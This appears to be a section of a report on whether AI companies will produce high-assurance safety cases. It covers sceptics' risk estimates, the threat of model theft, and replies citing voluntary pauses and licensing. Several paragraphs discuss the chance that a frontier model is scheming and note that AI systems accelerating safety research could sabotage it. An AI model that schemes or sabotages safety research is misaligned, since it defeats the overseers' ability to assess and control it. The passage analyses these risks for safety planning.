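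### Whether companies will ever make a high-assurance case

Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies will produce convincing safety cases for the most dangerous systems. They define a high-assurance safety case as a thorough argument, open to outside checks, that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime is very low, perhaps below 0.25%. They estimate that leading companies have less than a 20% chance of producing one if AI that outperforms the best human experts arrives within four years.

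The 0.25% figure is a judgement about what might be roughly acceptable, given that delaying AI also has downsides, such as deaths it could have prevented. Spread over 25 years, it is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 10,000 times the limit that Stuart Russell suggested for human extinction. If every company could use the whole allowance, the total risk allowed would also rise with the number of companies, so the sceptics would prefer to divide one allowance among the whole industry.

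They first argue that a company cannot show that its safeguards will contain a very dangerous model if a hostile government can steal the model, and that protecting it from the most capable intelligence agencies within a few years would be extremely difficult.

Scheming is the other main obstacle. The sceptics think only unusually favourable evidence would reduce the estimated chance that such a model is scheming to about 3%, and they give that outcome a probability of only about 15%. The company would then need safeguards that cut the remaining risk more than twelvefold to get it below 0.25%. Safeguards that worked 90% of the time would leave a risk of 0.3%, before counting theft or misuse by the company's own staff.

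AI systems could speed up safety research. On an optimistic estimate, they might add the equivalent of six years of work before the most powerful systems arrive. But about five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to sabotage the research, so the company would first need a safety case for those systems.

The sceptics also expect companies to go ahead without a safety case, because waiting for one could take many years and a company could lose its place at the frontier. Some sceptics think that an especially careful company should not wait, because it could use its advanced AI to reduce the danger from others. This is a version of the counterfactual claim, so Vitalik Buterin's objection in section 7 also applies to it.

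One reply is that companies have already begun to stop when they lack evidence. OpenAI's August hold on its largest planned training run, for example, was to last until the company had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause in November also support this reply. The companies gave something up in making these decisions, and a confident sceptic might not have predicted them, but they are much smaller than a halt lasting years.

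Another reply is that a safety case can be useful even when it fails, because it shows which claims lack support and where more research would help. The sceptics accept this up to a point, but they object to putting scarce effort into tests that would count in a company's favour if it passed and change nothing if it failed. They think the company would do better to look for ways to reduce the risk, or for evidence of danger clear enough to persuade others to act.

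The most serious reply is that the argument is only about what companies will do voluntarily. A reactor builder that cannot show its reactor is safe does not get a licence, however hard that is to show, and its competitors need licences too. A law could treat AI developers the same way and remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting. The sceptics thought strong government action was unlikely if AI advanced quickly, but accepted that clear evidence of misalignment could change that. Under such a law, a developer without the evidence would have to wait, and someone else would decide when the evidence was good enough, though the evidence would be no easier to gather.
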